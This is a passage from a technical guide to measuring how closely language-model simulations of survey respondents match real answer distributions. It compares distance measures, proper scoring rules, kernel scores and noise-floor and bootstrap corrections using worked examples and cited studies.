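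These numbers look high because a score of 0 requires every real person to be at one end of the scale and every simulated person at the other. Real answers are nearly always more spread out. The worst possible simulation of H, in which everyone answers "strongly disagree", still scores 0.46. If everyone answers "neither", the score is 0.76. Giving each option 20%, without knowing anything about the question, scores 0.94, better than B or C.

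In OpinionQA, nine models' scores against groups defined by traits such as income, religion and age were nearly all between 0.66 and 0.84. The smallest model, ada, with 350 million parameters, scored highest for most groups. The much larger text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.72. These scores don't show that ada had learned more about American opinion.

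Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. When *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* repeated the OpinionQA comparison, models tended to score higher on groups whose answers were spread more evenly over the options, which is also why Mongolia ranked so high in Liu and colleagues' test. People on low incomes and political moderates, who were among the groups base models matched best in Santurkar and colleagues' study, had some of the most even answers in the Pew surveys. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models in that study represented poorly, had some of the least even answers.

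Santurkar and colleagues computed the same score between groups of people, which is a better guide to interpreting the score than its raw 0-to-1 range. Most models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All 60 demographic groups matched the public better than any model did.

Dividing by the length of the scale also makes the average over questions depend partly on the mix of scale lengths. Moving 20% of people by one step gives a distance of 0.05 on a five-point question and 0.20 on a yes-or-no question. If some options have codes that aren't whole numbers, the number of options may not give the right divisor. For codes of 1, 1.5 and 2, the greatest possible distance is 1, although there are three options. *ChronoCulture* (2026) handles this by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest codes.

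### Are the steps equal?

Counting in scale steps relies on the unproven assumption, mentioned earlier, that the options are equally spaced. Hong and colleagues object that the Wasserstein distance needs a meaningful distance between options, which many multiple-choice questions don't have. The more general formula used in *ChronoCulture* makes the spacing visible:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_k-G_k|\,(a_{k+1}-a_k),$$

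where $a_k$ is the number assigned to option $k$.

Suppose the important divide is between people who agree and people who don't, so an analyst codes the five options as 1, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 5. The step from "neither" to "agree" is then 2.5, and the other steps are 0.5. A's distance rises from 0.20 to 0.50, B's rises to 0.70, and C's stays at 0.40. C replaces A as the best simulation, although the shares haven't changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, by contrast, stays the same under any recoding that keeps the options in order.

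How much this matters depends on whether such a recoding is plausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how unequal the steps are by dividing their standard deviation by the largest value it could have, so that 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale. The recoding above has a value of 0.5. For A to fall behind C, the step from "neither" to "agree" must cover more than half the scale, which means a value above about 0.33. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, people's use of response scales departed only mildly from equal steps, and extreme departures were rare, so A's lead over C is fairly safe.

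When two simulations are at similar distances from H, changing the step sizes can reverse their ranking. Suppose a fourth simulation matches H except that it moves 22% of people from "agree" to "strongly agree". With equal steps its distance is 0.22, slightly worse than A's 0.20. If the step from "neither" to "agree" is 1.2, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is 0.9 and the other two are 0.95, the fourth simulation scores 0.20 and A scores 0.24. This recoding has a value of only 0.07 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure.

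They found something similar when they reproduced the results of 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimated effects could change sign under some recoding that kept the answers in order, but only about 25% could do so under a plausible recoding. The signs were more robust than the relative sizes of effects. These are regression results, but an evaluator can easily apply the same check to distances between distributions by recomputing them under a few mildly unequal codings and treating any ranking that changes as a tie.

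### Models that change places

Different measures also give conflicting results in real evaluations. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used both total variation and Wasserstein distance to score models on 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality. Some were base models, which are trained only to continue text. These answered freely in an interview format, and another model then assigned each reply to an option. The paper compared three base models with a guess that gives each option an equal share, both for the whole public and for six groups. The base models beat this guess in 20 of the 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 on total variation.

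For example, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model had an average total variation of 0.274, marginally worse than the guess's 0.271. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.443 steps, compared with 0.582 for the guess. The model put about as many answers in the wrong category as the guess did, but they tended to be closer to the right one. An evaluator who used only total variation would conclude that the model was no better than the guess.

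Converting these results to a 0-to-1 alignment score again compresses the differences. The greatest possible distance on these questions is three steps, so the equal-share guess would score 0.81. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.6 stating the percentages directly, would score 0.91, and the worst would score 0.77.

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found a sharper disagreement in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, to reproduce a survey on how 20 practitioners deal with alarms in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Each model generated ten groups of 20 simulated respondents, and the researchers compared the resulting percentages with the published ones.

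They used two scores. The first was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which made all the models look close to the practitioners. The second was $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where

$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(q_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}.$$

This produced "a markedly different ranking" and showed large mismatches for most models. Random variation between runs can't explain them, because each model gave almost the same distribution every time.

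Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the difference to rare answers. The chi-square measure divides each squared error by the share of humans who chose the option, so an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.02 if that share is 50% and 0.20 if it is 5%. The models too often chose options that few practitioners had chosen, and these errors counted heavily in the second score.

They also describe the chi-square score as a measure of absolute fit and the Jensen–Shannon score as one of relative similarity. That distinction is doubtful, since both compare the same two distributions. The two scores also have no common scale. Simulation A from the invented example gets a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.94 and a chi-square score of 0.77. The Jensen–Shannon score looks so high partly because the divergence shrinks quickly as errors get smaller. If A had moved 10% of people instead of 20%, its divergence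 would fall from 0.059 to 0.013. A drop from one score to the other therefore means little by itself, and the change in ranking is the more useful finding.

Even the ranking may be unreliable, because each of the 20 practitioners is 5% of the sample. One person choosing a rare option can greatly change the chi-square value, and the value is infinite if the model gives any share to an option that nobody chose. Neither score uses the order of the options, although some questions had Likert scales.

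### Choosing a distance

For a question on an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is the best general choice. It is easiest to understand when reported in scale steps, alongside the difference in means and the two standard deviations. An evaluator who needs a 0-to-1 score to combine questions with different numbers of answer options should also report the score of a guess that gives every option an equal share.

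If a client will publish only the percentage who agree, the error in that percentage is more relevant than any distance over the whole scale. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is useful when the client hasn't decided where to split the scale, because it gives the largest error any split could produce. It also suits scales whose steps are clearly unequal, as long as the evaluator checks the spread separately.

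Total variation is the easiest measure to explain for options with no order, such as religions or brands. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses it for unordered questions and Wasserstein for ordered ones. Jensen–Shannon is a reasonable alternative for unordered questions if the report states the logarithm's base and whether it gives the divergence or its square root. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square are worth considering when rare answers matter most, as in a survey about severe side effects, but the human sample must be large enough to estimate the shares of those answers well.

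Combining measures still requires choosing how much each should count. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the normalised Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance with equal weights. For simulation A, these are 0.05 and 0.24, so most of the combined score comes from the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the scale.

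## Ranked probability, energy and kernel scores

The distances in the previous section compare two complete distributions, but an evaluator often has only one. A model may give percentages for how a 45-year-old nurse would answer, while the survey contains that nurse's single answer. A scoring rule turns the predicted distribution and the actual answer into a penalty, and the average penalty over many people scores the whole simulation. Each score in this section also yields a distance between distributions, so an evaluator can use the same method for individuals and for populations.

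### Proper scores

Let $G$ be the predicted distribution, $F$ the real one and $S(G,y)$ the penalty when someone answers $y$. Write $S(G,F)$ for the average penalty when the answers come from $F$. The standard definition comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind a widely cited 2007 article. A scoring rule is proper if

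$$S(F,F)\le S(G,F)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $G=F$. In other words, no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery define scores as rewards, so their signs are the reverse of those used here. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed these rules in the 1970s as a way to assess forecasts.

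Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose an evaluator scores a model by the average probability it gave to each person's actual answer, with higher averages being better. For the human distribution H from the previous section (10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% on a five-point scale), predicting H exactly gives an average of 0.225. Predicting that everyone chooses "neither", the most common answer, gives 0.30. The evaluator would therefore rank a simulation with no variation above a perfect one.

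Taking the logarithm fixes this, because the log score, $-\log q_y$, is strictly proper, where $q_y$ is the probability given to the actual answer. Its average exceeds the lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the simulated one. Like that divergence, the log score ignores the order of the options and can be infinite.

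### The ranked probability score

For a yes-or-no event, the simplest strictly proper score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, coded 1 or 0. The ranked probability score (RPS) applies this to the question "is the answer at or below point $k$?" for each point except the last:

$$\text{RPS}(G,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(G_k-I_k\big)^2,$$

where $G_k$ is the predicted cumulative share and $I_k$ is 1 if $y\le k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is H, with cumulative shares of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and the person answers 4. The values of $I_k$ are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the penalty is $0.01+0.09+0.36+0.0225=0.4825$. If the person had answered 5, it would be 1.1825.

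The next table shows the penalties for three predictions. C is the simulation from the previous section that has the right mean but too little spread.

| Prediction | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average over H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.6675 |
| C | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.43 | 0.7075 |
| Everyone answers 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |

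H does best overall. C has a lower penalty than H for the 30% of people who answer "neither" but a higher one for everyone else.

This will always happen, whatever the human distribution. At a single point $k$, a share $F_k$ of people have $I_k=1$ and the rest have $I_k=0$. The average penalty at that point is

$$F_k(1-G_k)^2+(1-F_k)G_k^2=(F_k-G_k)^2+F_k(1-F_k).$$

Adding up the points gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{RPS}=\sum_k (F_k-G_k)^2+\sum_k F_k(1-F_k).$$

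The first sum is zero only when all the cumulative shares are right, so the RPS is strictly proper. The second sum measures how much people differ from one another. For H it is $0.09+0.21+0.24+0.1275=0.6675$. It depends only on the human data, so no prediction of the population's distribution can reduce it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Constant from the human data | 0.6675 | 0.6675 | 0.6675 |
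| Expected RPS | 0.7075 | 0.7875 | 0.7075 |

The constant is so large that even B, which moves a fifth of the people three steps, has an expected RPS only 18% above the minimum. The constant also varies between questions. If 90% of people answer 3 and 5% each answer 2 and 4, the constant is only 0.095, so a lower raw score on that question than on H may just mean that people agree more. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of cases can confuse how predictable the cases are with how good the forecasts are. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) recommends score divergences, which subtract the constant so that a perfect match scores zero and the ranking of the models stays the same.

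Some evaluators also divide the RPS by $K-1$ so they can average scores across questions with different numbers of options. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this for the five-point and seven-point questions in their test of decision models. After the division, the constant for H is 0.167, so evaluators need to state which version they use. For answers on a continuous scale, such as a percentage or an amount of money, an integral replaces the sum, giving the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). On a scale with whole-number steps, the CRPS equals the undivided RPS.

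### Why A and C tie

A and C have the same expected RPS, although C's Wasserstein distance is twice A's. A has one gap of 20 percentage points between the cumulative shares, and C has four gaps of 10 points each. The Wasserstein distance adds the gaps, but the RPS adds their squares, and $0.2^2$ equals $4\times 0.1^2$.

The RPS squares each gap between the cumulative distributions, so halving a gap cuts its contribution by three quarters. An error spread thinly over the scale therefore counts for less than the same total error at one point. Silicon samples typically vary too little, and this error is often spread thinly, so the RPS penalises it less than the Wasserstein distance does.

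A good reason for squaring is that it reflects the losses from decisions based on the simulated share. For example, many organisations might each run a campaign only if the share of people who agree is above their own break-even level. An error in the simulated share changes the decision only for organisations whose break-even level lies between the simulated and real shares. The loss from each wrong decision is the distance from that break-even level to the real share. If the gap between the shares doubles, twice as many organisations decide wrongly, and their average loss also doubles. Averaged over all break-even levels, the loss is half the squared gap. Gneiting and Raftery describe this link for yes-or-no forecasts, where the squared score gives equal weight to every ratio of costs to losses. An evaluator who knows the actual break-even level can check the decision at that level directly.

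### The same score from average distances

The energy score starts from distances between answers, without any cumulative shares:

$$\text{ES}(G,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the prediction. The first term is the average distance between simulated answers and the real one. The second is half the average distance between simulated answers themselves. Without it, a model could lower its penalty by giving the same middling answer every time.

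For the prediction H and a person who answers 4, the first term is 1.15 steps and the second is 0.6675. The difference is 0.4825, exactly the RPS found above. They agree because the number of steps between two answers is the number of points $k$ at which one answer is at or below $k$ and the other is above it. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|=\sum_k\big(G_k+I_k-2G_kI_k\big),\qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|=\sum_k G_k(1-G_k).$$

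Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\sum_k(G_k^2-2G_kI_k+I_k)$. Because $I_k$ is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the sum is $\sum_k(G_k-I_k)^2$.

The energy score and the RPS are identical only when the steps between option codes are equal and the RPS is not divided by $K-1$. If the codes are unequally spaced, the energy score multiplies each squared gap by the width of its step, while the RPS still counts all gaps equally. With the codes 1, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 5 used earlier, the width-weighted sums are 0.10 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.04 for C, so C now scores clearly better than A.

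The energy distance compares two populations in the same way:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|=2\sum_k(F_k-G_k)^2,$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are human answers. It is 0.08 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.08 for C. In C, simulated answers are on average 1.125 steps from human answers, which is closer than human answers are to each other (1.335). But the simulated answers are only 0.835 steps from one another, so the distance is $2.25-0.835-1.335=0.08$. The comparison within each group reveals that C is too narrow.

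*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) calls the sum of squared gaps the Cramér distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call it the integrated quadratic distance. Others report the energy distance, which is twice as large, or the square root of either quantity. The result for simulation A could therefore be published as 0.04, 0.08, 0.20 or 0.28.

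### The Wasserstein distance to single answers

Averaging the Wasserstein distance between each predicted distribution and each person's answer doesn't give a proper score. The distance to a single answer is $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$, the first term of the energy score, and it lacks the second term that makes the energy score proper.

| Prediction | Average Wasserstein distance to single answers from H | Expected RPS |
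|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.125 | 0.7075 |
| H (exactly right) | 1.335 | 0.6675 |
| A | 1.375 | 0.7075 |
| B | 1.435 | 0.7875 |

The exact distribution ranks third, behind the narrow simulation and the one with no variation. The best prediction on this measure always puts everyone at the median. Dividing by the length of the scale doesn't change the ranking, because it changes all the values by the same factor.

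The problem shrinks as the number of real answers grows. At each point on the scale, the expected absolute gap between the predicted and observed cumulative shares is smallest when the prediction equals the median cumulative share across samples of that size. With five people drawn from H, the prediction with the lowest expected Wasserstein distance is 0%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, which leaves out "strongly disagree". With ten people, it is 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10%, which is close to H. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that the distortion persisted in larger samples on a continuous scale. In their simulations, a set of evenly spaced points scored better than the true uniform distribution for samples of up to 25 observations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic had the same fault for samples of up to five.

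The earlier recommendation to use the Wasserstein distance therefore still holds for a national distribution estimated from hundreds of people, but not for individual answers or small groups with a handful of respondents. Pooling the answers before computing the distance avoids the worst of the problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* takes another precaution for individual predictions by reporting the Brier and log scores, which are both proper, alongside distance-based measures. The models did worse than simple demographic baselines on the proper scores too.

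The same flaw affects training a simulator on individual answers. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for any sample size there is a distribution with real variation for which the best-scoring prediction puts all its probability on one outcome. They also trained a small model on data with three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 10. The model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability, so it couldn't match the data exactly. When training minimised the Wasserstein distance to one sampled outcome at a time, the model put most of its probability on 0. Training with the Cramér distance gave a solution close to the one that minimises the true Wasserstein distance.

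In a larger test, they trained a neural network to predict the year in which a song was written, from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest prediction error and the lowest Wasserstein loss, even compared with minimising the Wasserstein loss directly. They conclude that the Cramér distance is "strictly superior" for machine learning. Their argument concerns learning from small samples, so it doesn't show that the Wasserstein distance is a poor way to compare two distributions that are already well estimated. They also point out that when there are finitely many outcomes, keeping a running tally of the observed distribution is enough to avoid the bias, which is easy to do for a five-point scale.

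### How a kernel defines an error

The RPS treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as closer together than "agree" and "disagree". An evaluator can make a different choice by specifying a kernel, a function $\kappa(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two answers. The corresponding kernel score is

$$S_\kappa(G,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,y)+\kappa(y,y).$$

It is proper if the kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that $\sum_i\sum_j c_ic_j\,\kappa(i,j)$ is never negative, whatever the numbers $c_i$. Gneiting and Raftery write the same family in terms of dissimilarities instead, as in the energy score. The average kernel score exceeds its minimum by

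$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,Y),$$

the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). On a survey scale, an evaluator can compute it directly as $\sum_i\sum_j d_id_j\,\kappa(i,j)$, where $d_i$ is the simulated share of option $i$ minus the human share.

Setting $\kappa(x,y)=\min(x,y)-1$ gives the RPS. This kernel counts how many steps up from the bottom of the scale two answers share. Answers of 4 and 5 share three steps, while answers of 2 and 5 share one.

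The simplest alternative is an exact-match kernel, which is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. It gives the Brier score for several categories, $1-2q_y+\sum_j q_j^2$, and its divergence is the sum of squared differences between the shares in each category. A and B each have two shares wrong by 20 points, which gives 0.08. C has one share wrong by 20 points and two by 10, which gives 0.06. C therefore scores best, and B's three-step error counts no more than A's one-step error.

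With a Gaussian kernel, $\kappa(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$, similarity falls gradually with distance, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. For A, the shares differ by −0.2 at point 3 and +0.2 at point 4. With a width of one step, neighbouring answers have a similarity of 0.607, so the squared discrepancy is $0.08\times(1-0.607)=0.031$.

| Kernel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Brier) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
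| Gaussian, width 1 step | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.049 |
| Shared steps (RPS) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, width 10 steps | 0.00040 | 0.00352 | 0.00005 |

The discrepancies are only comparable within a row. With a kernel width of ten steps, C looks nearly perfect although it has lost all of the strong disagreement. When the kernel is much wider than the scale, the squared discrepancy is approximately the squared difference in means divided by $\sigma^2$, and C has the right mean, so its discrepancy is close to zero. This kernel is still strictly proper, because only the exact distribution gives a discrepancy of exactly zero. But in any ordinary survey, a discrepancy of 0.00005 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. A strictly proper score can therefore fail to detect errors that matter.

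Researchers often choose the width automatically. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used 67 grammatical features to measure how closely the writing of seven open models resembled human writing. The study set the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of human texts, and kept it fixed within each type of text, such as news or conversation, because discrepancies from different kernels are not comparable. In the five-point example, pooling the human answers with those from A, B or C gives a median distance of one step in each case. But if most people give the same answer, the median distance can be zero, and the evaluator has to choose a width by hand.

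The energy score has a similar setting. Gneiting and Raftery allow the distance $|x-y|^\beta$ for any exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 2. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every wrong answer counts the same and the ranking becomes the Brier score's. At 2, only the mean matters, and the score is no longer strictly proper. With the RPS scaling, the divergence for A is always 0.04, while C's is

$$0.04\times 2^{\beta}-0.01\times 4^{\beta}.$$

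This reaches its maximum of 0.04 at $\beta=1$. C therefore ties with A at the usual exponent of 1 and beats it at every other exponent. A Gaussian kernel one step wide puts A ahead instead, so the ranking of two simulations this close depends on which kernel the evaluator chooses.

### Estimating the scores from samples

If the model states percentages, an evaluator can put them straight into these formulas. If it gives only individual answers, the evaluator has to estimate the prediction from $m$ of them, and the usual estimate of the energy score is

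$$\frac1m\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|.$$

The double sum includes each answer's zero distance from itself, so it understates how much the answers vary. On average, this makes the penalty too large by $\frac1m\sum_k G_k(1-G_k)$. Replacing $m^2$ with $m(m-1)$ removes the bias if the draws are independent.

For a perfect simulation of H, the expected penalty with 20 draws is 5% too large. With one draw it is 1.335, twice the correct value. It would therefore be unfair to compare the raw RPS of a model that gives one answer per persona with that of a decision model that returns all the probabilities. A single draw gives no information about spread, so the evaluator would need at least two answers per persona to make the correction.

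Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this effect by replacing each decision model's probabilities with 20 answers drawn from them and scoring both versions. The sampled version was worse by a median of 5% of the RPS for predicting the answer frequencies of other people. The decision models' probabilities were about as uncertain as the population's answers, so the formula predicts a loss of about this size.

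The comparison of two populations has a bias from each sample. With $n$ human answers and $m$ simulated ones, the expected sum of squared gaps is

$$\sum_k(F_k-G_k)^2+\frac1n\sum_kF_k(1-F_k)+\frac1m\sum_kG_k(1-G_k).$$

For two samples of 100 from H, this comes to 0.013 even though the simulation is perfect. The human term is the same for every simulation tested on the same survey, so it doesn't affect their ranking on average, but the simulated term can affect it because it is larger for simulations with more variety. If the human shares are known exactly and each simulation consists of 20 answers, the expected value is 0.073 for A and 0.061 for C, so the uncorrected estimate favours C, the narrower simulation, although their true values are equal.

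Evaluators can remove the bias by subtracting one term for the humans and a matching term for the simulation. The human term is $\sum_k\hat F_k(1-\hat F_k)/(n-1)$, where $\hat F_k$ is the observed cumulative share. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative when the two distributions are close. Evaluators should keep negative values when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zeros would bias the average upward again. The correction assumes independent draws from one distribution. A fixed panel of different personas usually varies less between runs than independent draws would, so the correction may subtract too much. Survey weights usually make the human sample less informative than its size suggests, which makes the human term larger.

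Nieth and colleagues used the uncorrected estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, but compared it with the discrepancy between two human samples of the same size. That discrepancy has a similar bias, so it is a fairer reference point than zero.

### Several questions at once

The energy score extends to a person's whole set of answers by replacing the absolute difference with the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

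$$\text{ES}(P,\mathbf y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert,$$

where $P$ is the predicted joint distribution, $\mathbf y$ is the list of one person's real answers and $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf X'$ are two lists drawn from $P$. Gneiting and Raftery state that it is strictly proper, so in principle it detects any error in the joint distribution. If the questions have scales of different lengths, the analyst should first divide each answer by the range of its scale. Otherwise a ten-point question will count for much more than a yes-or-no one.

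In practice, though, the energy score isn't very sensitive to errors in how answers relate to each other. Suppose half of people answer yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, coded 1 and 0, and the answers have a correlation of 0.3. One simulation gets both percentages right but makes the answers unrelated. Another moves 10% of people from no to yes on the first question, taking half of them from those who said yes to the second question and half from those who said no.

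| Measure | Correlation lost | One percentage wrong by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate RPS divergences, added up | 0 | 0.010 |
| Energy distance | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Exact match on pairs of answers | 0.023 | 0.010 |

A simulation that loses the whole correlation between answers has a slightly smaller energy distance from the real responses than one that gets a single percentage wrong by 10 points. Losing the correlation raises the expected energy score only from 0.420 to 0.427. The effect is small because the squared straight-line distance between two people is a sum of squared differences, one for each question, and the average of that sum depends only on each question's distribution, not on how the answers are linked. The correlation affects the energy score only because the formula takes the square root of the sum before averaging. If the analyst adds up absolute differences instead,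 the correlation has no effect, and the score becomes the sum of the separate RPS values.

The exact-match kernel is more sensitive because it treats each combination of answers as its own category. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, used it to test a version of the decision model Jev on pairs and triples of two-option questions from Pew surveys. Giving the model a person's recorded answer to one question improved the average Brier score for pairs of answers by 0.015 on personal finance and by 0.047 on predictions for 2050. A joint score still doesn't replace a direct check of the association, since the odds ratios they also reported showed that some of the links between answers remained too strong or too weak.

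Exact matching also quickly becomes impractical. Three two-option questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but 20 five-point questions have about 95 trillion, so almost no simulated respondent would match a real one. Exact matching treats a respondent with one wrong answer out of 20 the same as one with all 20 wrong.

A simple alternative is to compute an ordinary RPS on the sum or difference of two answers. In the example above, 35% of real people answer yes to exactly one of the two questions, but this rises to 50% when the answers are unrelated. The RPS divergence for the sum is 0.011 for the lost correlation and 0.005 for the 10-point error. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (Kanazawa, 2025) uses the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that the distributions of all weighted sums of a set of variables determine their joint distribution.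 A few well-chosen sums won't detect every difference, but they can test the relationships between answers that a particular study depends on.

### When to use each score

The RPS is the natural choice when a model predicts a distribution for each person and the survey has one answer from each. For a single population on an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is easier to explain, but the sum of squared gaps is better for ranking simulations when either sample is small because it has a simple bias correction. Because the gaps are squared, reporting the two standard deviations is even more useful with this sum than with the Wasserstein distance.

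The Brier score suits questions whose options have no order, and also short combinations of answers. The log score suits cases where giving almost no probability to a real answer would be a serious failure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė kept the score finite by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every forecast. Anyone doing this should fix the percentage in advance, because it limits how large the penalty can be.

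For long lists of answers, the energy score gives a useful overall comparison, but it needs a separate measure of correlation. Gaussian kernels are most useful for data without a short, natural scale, such as the numerical features of free-text replies. On a five-point question, they require choosing a width and add little benefit. A study that uses a Gaussian kernel should report the width and the results at half and double that width.

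Proper scores often rank imperfect models differently. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared models that predict numerical outcomes on 101 data sets and found that their order depended on the score. It also cites an earlier study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a score didn't always produce the best result on that score. An evaluator should therefore choose the score, like the readout, before seeing how the models rank.

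## Sampling noise, baselines and significance tests

A score of 0.04 means little unless you know what a perfect simulation and a simple guess would score on the same data. The perfect simulation's score depends mostly on how many people answered the survey, while the guess's score depends on the question. Some published simulations do worse than the simple guess.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance to expect between two random samples from the same population, so it is also the average score of a perfect simulation. For the sum of squared gaps between cumulative shares, it follows from the formula in the previous section when the true gaps are zero:

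$$\text{floor}=\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\sum_kF_k(1-F_k),$$

where $n$ is the number of human answers and $m$ the number of simulated ones. For the human distribution H used above, the sum is 0.6675. With 500 answers on each side, the floor is about 0.0027. With a human group of 40 and 500 simulated answers, it is about 0.018.

The table compares a perfect simulation of H with the true distances of simulations A, B and C. The floors in the last two rows are approximate.

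| Measure | Perfect, 500 people | Perfect, 40 people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.0027 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein (scale steps) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 40 people, a perfect simulation's Wasserstein distance is on average about as large as A's real error. Individual comparisons also vary a lot around the average. In one comparison out of twenty, a perfect simulation's sum of squared gaps would exceed roughly 0.0075 with 500 people and 0.05 with 40.

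Groups this small are common. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) notes that one wave of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. The paper found that uncorrected noise in small groups produced spurious findings, so it recommends including a noise floor in every audit of a silicon sample.

The simulated sample can also be smaller than it looks. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct prompts among them, depending on the question set. If 500 independent respondents split evenly on an option, the typical error in its share is 1.8 percentage points. If each distinct prompt counts as one respondent, the typical error is 3.7 to 5.3 points.

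Adding simulated respondents shrinks only the $1/m$ term, so it can't correct a model's bias. When simulation A is compared with 500 real respondents, the expected sum of squared gaps is 0.048 with 100 simulated answers and 0.041 with 10,000. A's own error accounts for 0.04 of that 0.041.

### Split halves and the bootstrap

An evaluator can also measure the noise by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves, comparing the halves with the chosen score, and repeating this many times. This works even for scores that have no simple formula. But it overstates the noise in the full survey, because each half has half as many people. For a 500-person sample from H, the average sum of squared gaps between the halves is 0.0053. A model that stated H's percentages exactly would average 0.0013 against all 500 people, partly because its prediction has no sampling error.

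Bafna and colleagues split their Baltimore respondents in half 1,000 times. Rankings of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.98 between the two halves, but rankings by the size of the gap between ideological groups correlated at only 0.35. On this second ranking, one fine-tuned model correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, higher than the other half did but below the roughly $\sqrt{0.35}=0.59$ that a noise-free, correct prediction would reach. With the full sample, such a prediction would reach about 0.72.

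Noise can also exaggerate a model's faults. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of the variance between societies' average survey answers is sampling noise. This noise makes the societies look more different than they are, so a model that understates their differences seems to do so by more than it really does. The paper corrects for this by splitting the respondents into halves and using only the variation that both halves share.

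The bootstrap estimates how much a score would change with a different sample. The evaluator draws 500 respondents with replacement from a survey of 500 people, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each person's weight and answers together. The evaluator recomputes the score, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

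Bootstrapped distances between simulated and real distributions are too large on average, because each resample adds sampling noise to data that already contain some. A confidence interval taken directly from these distances can exclude zero even for a perfect simulation. The bootstrap is more reliable for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as the error in a mean or the difference between two models' scores.

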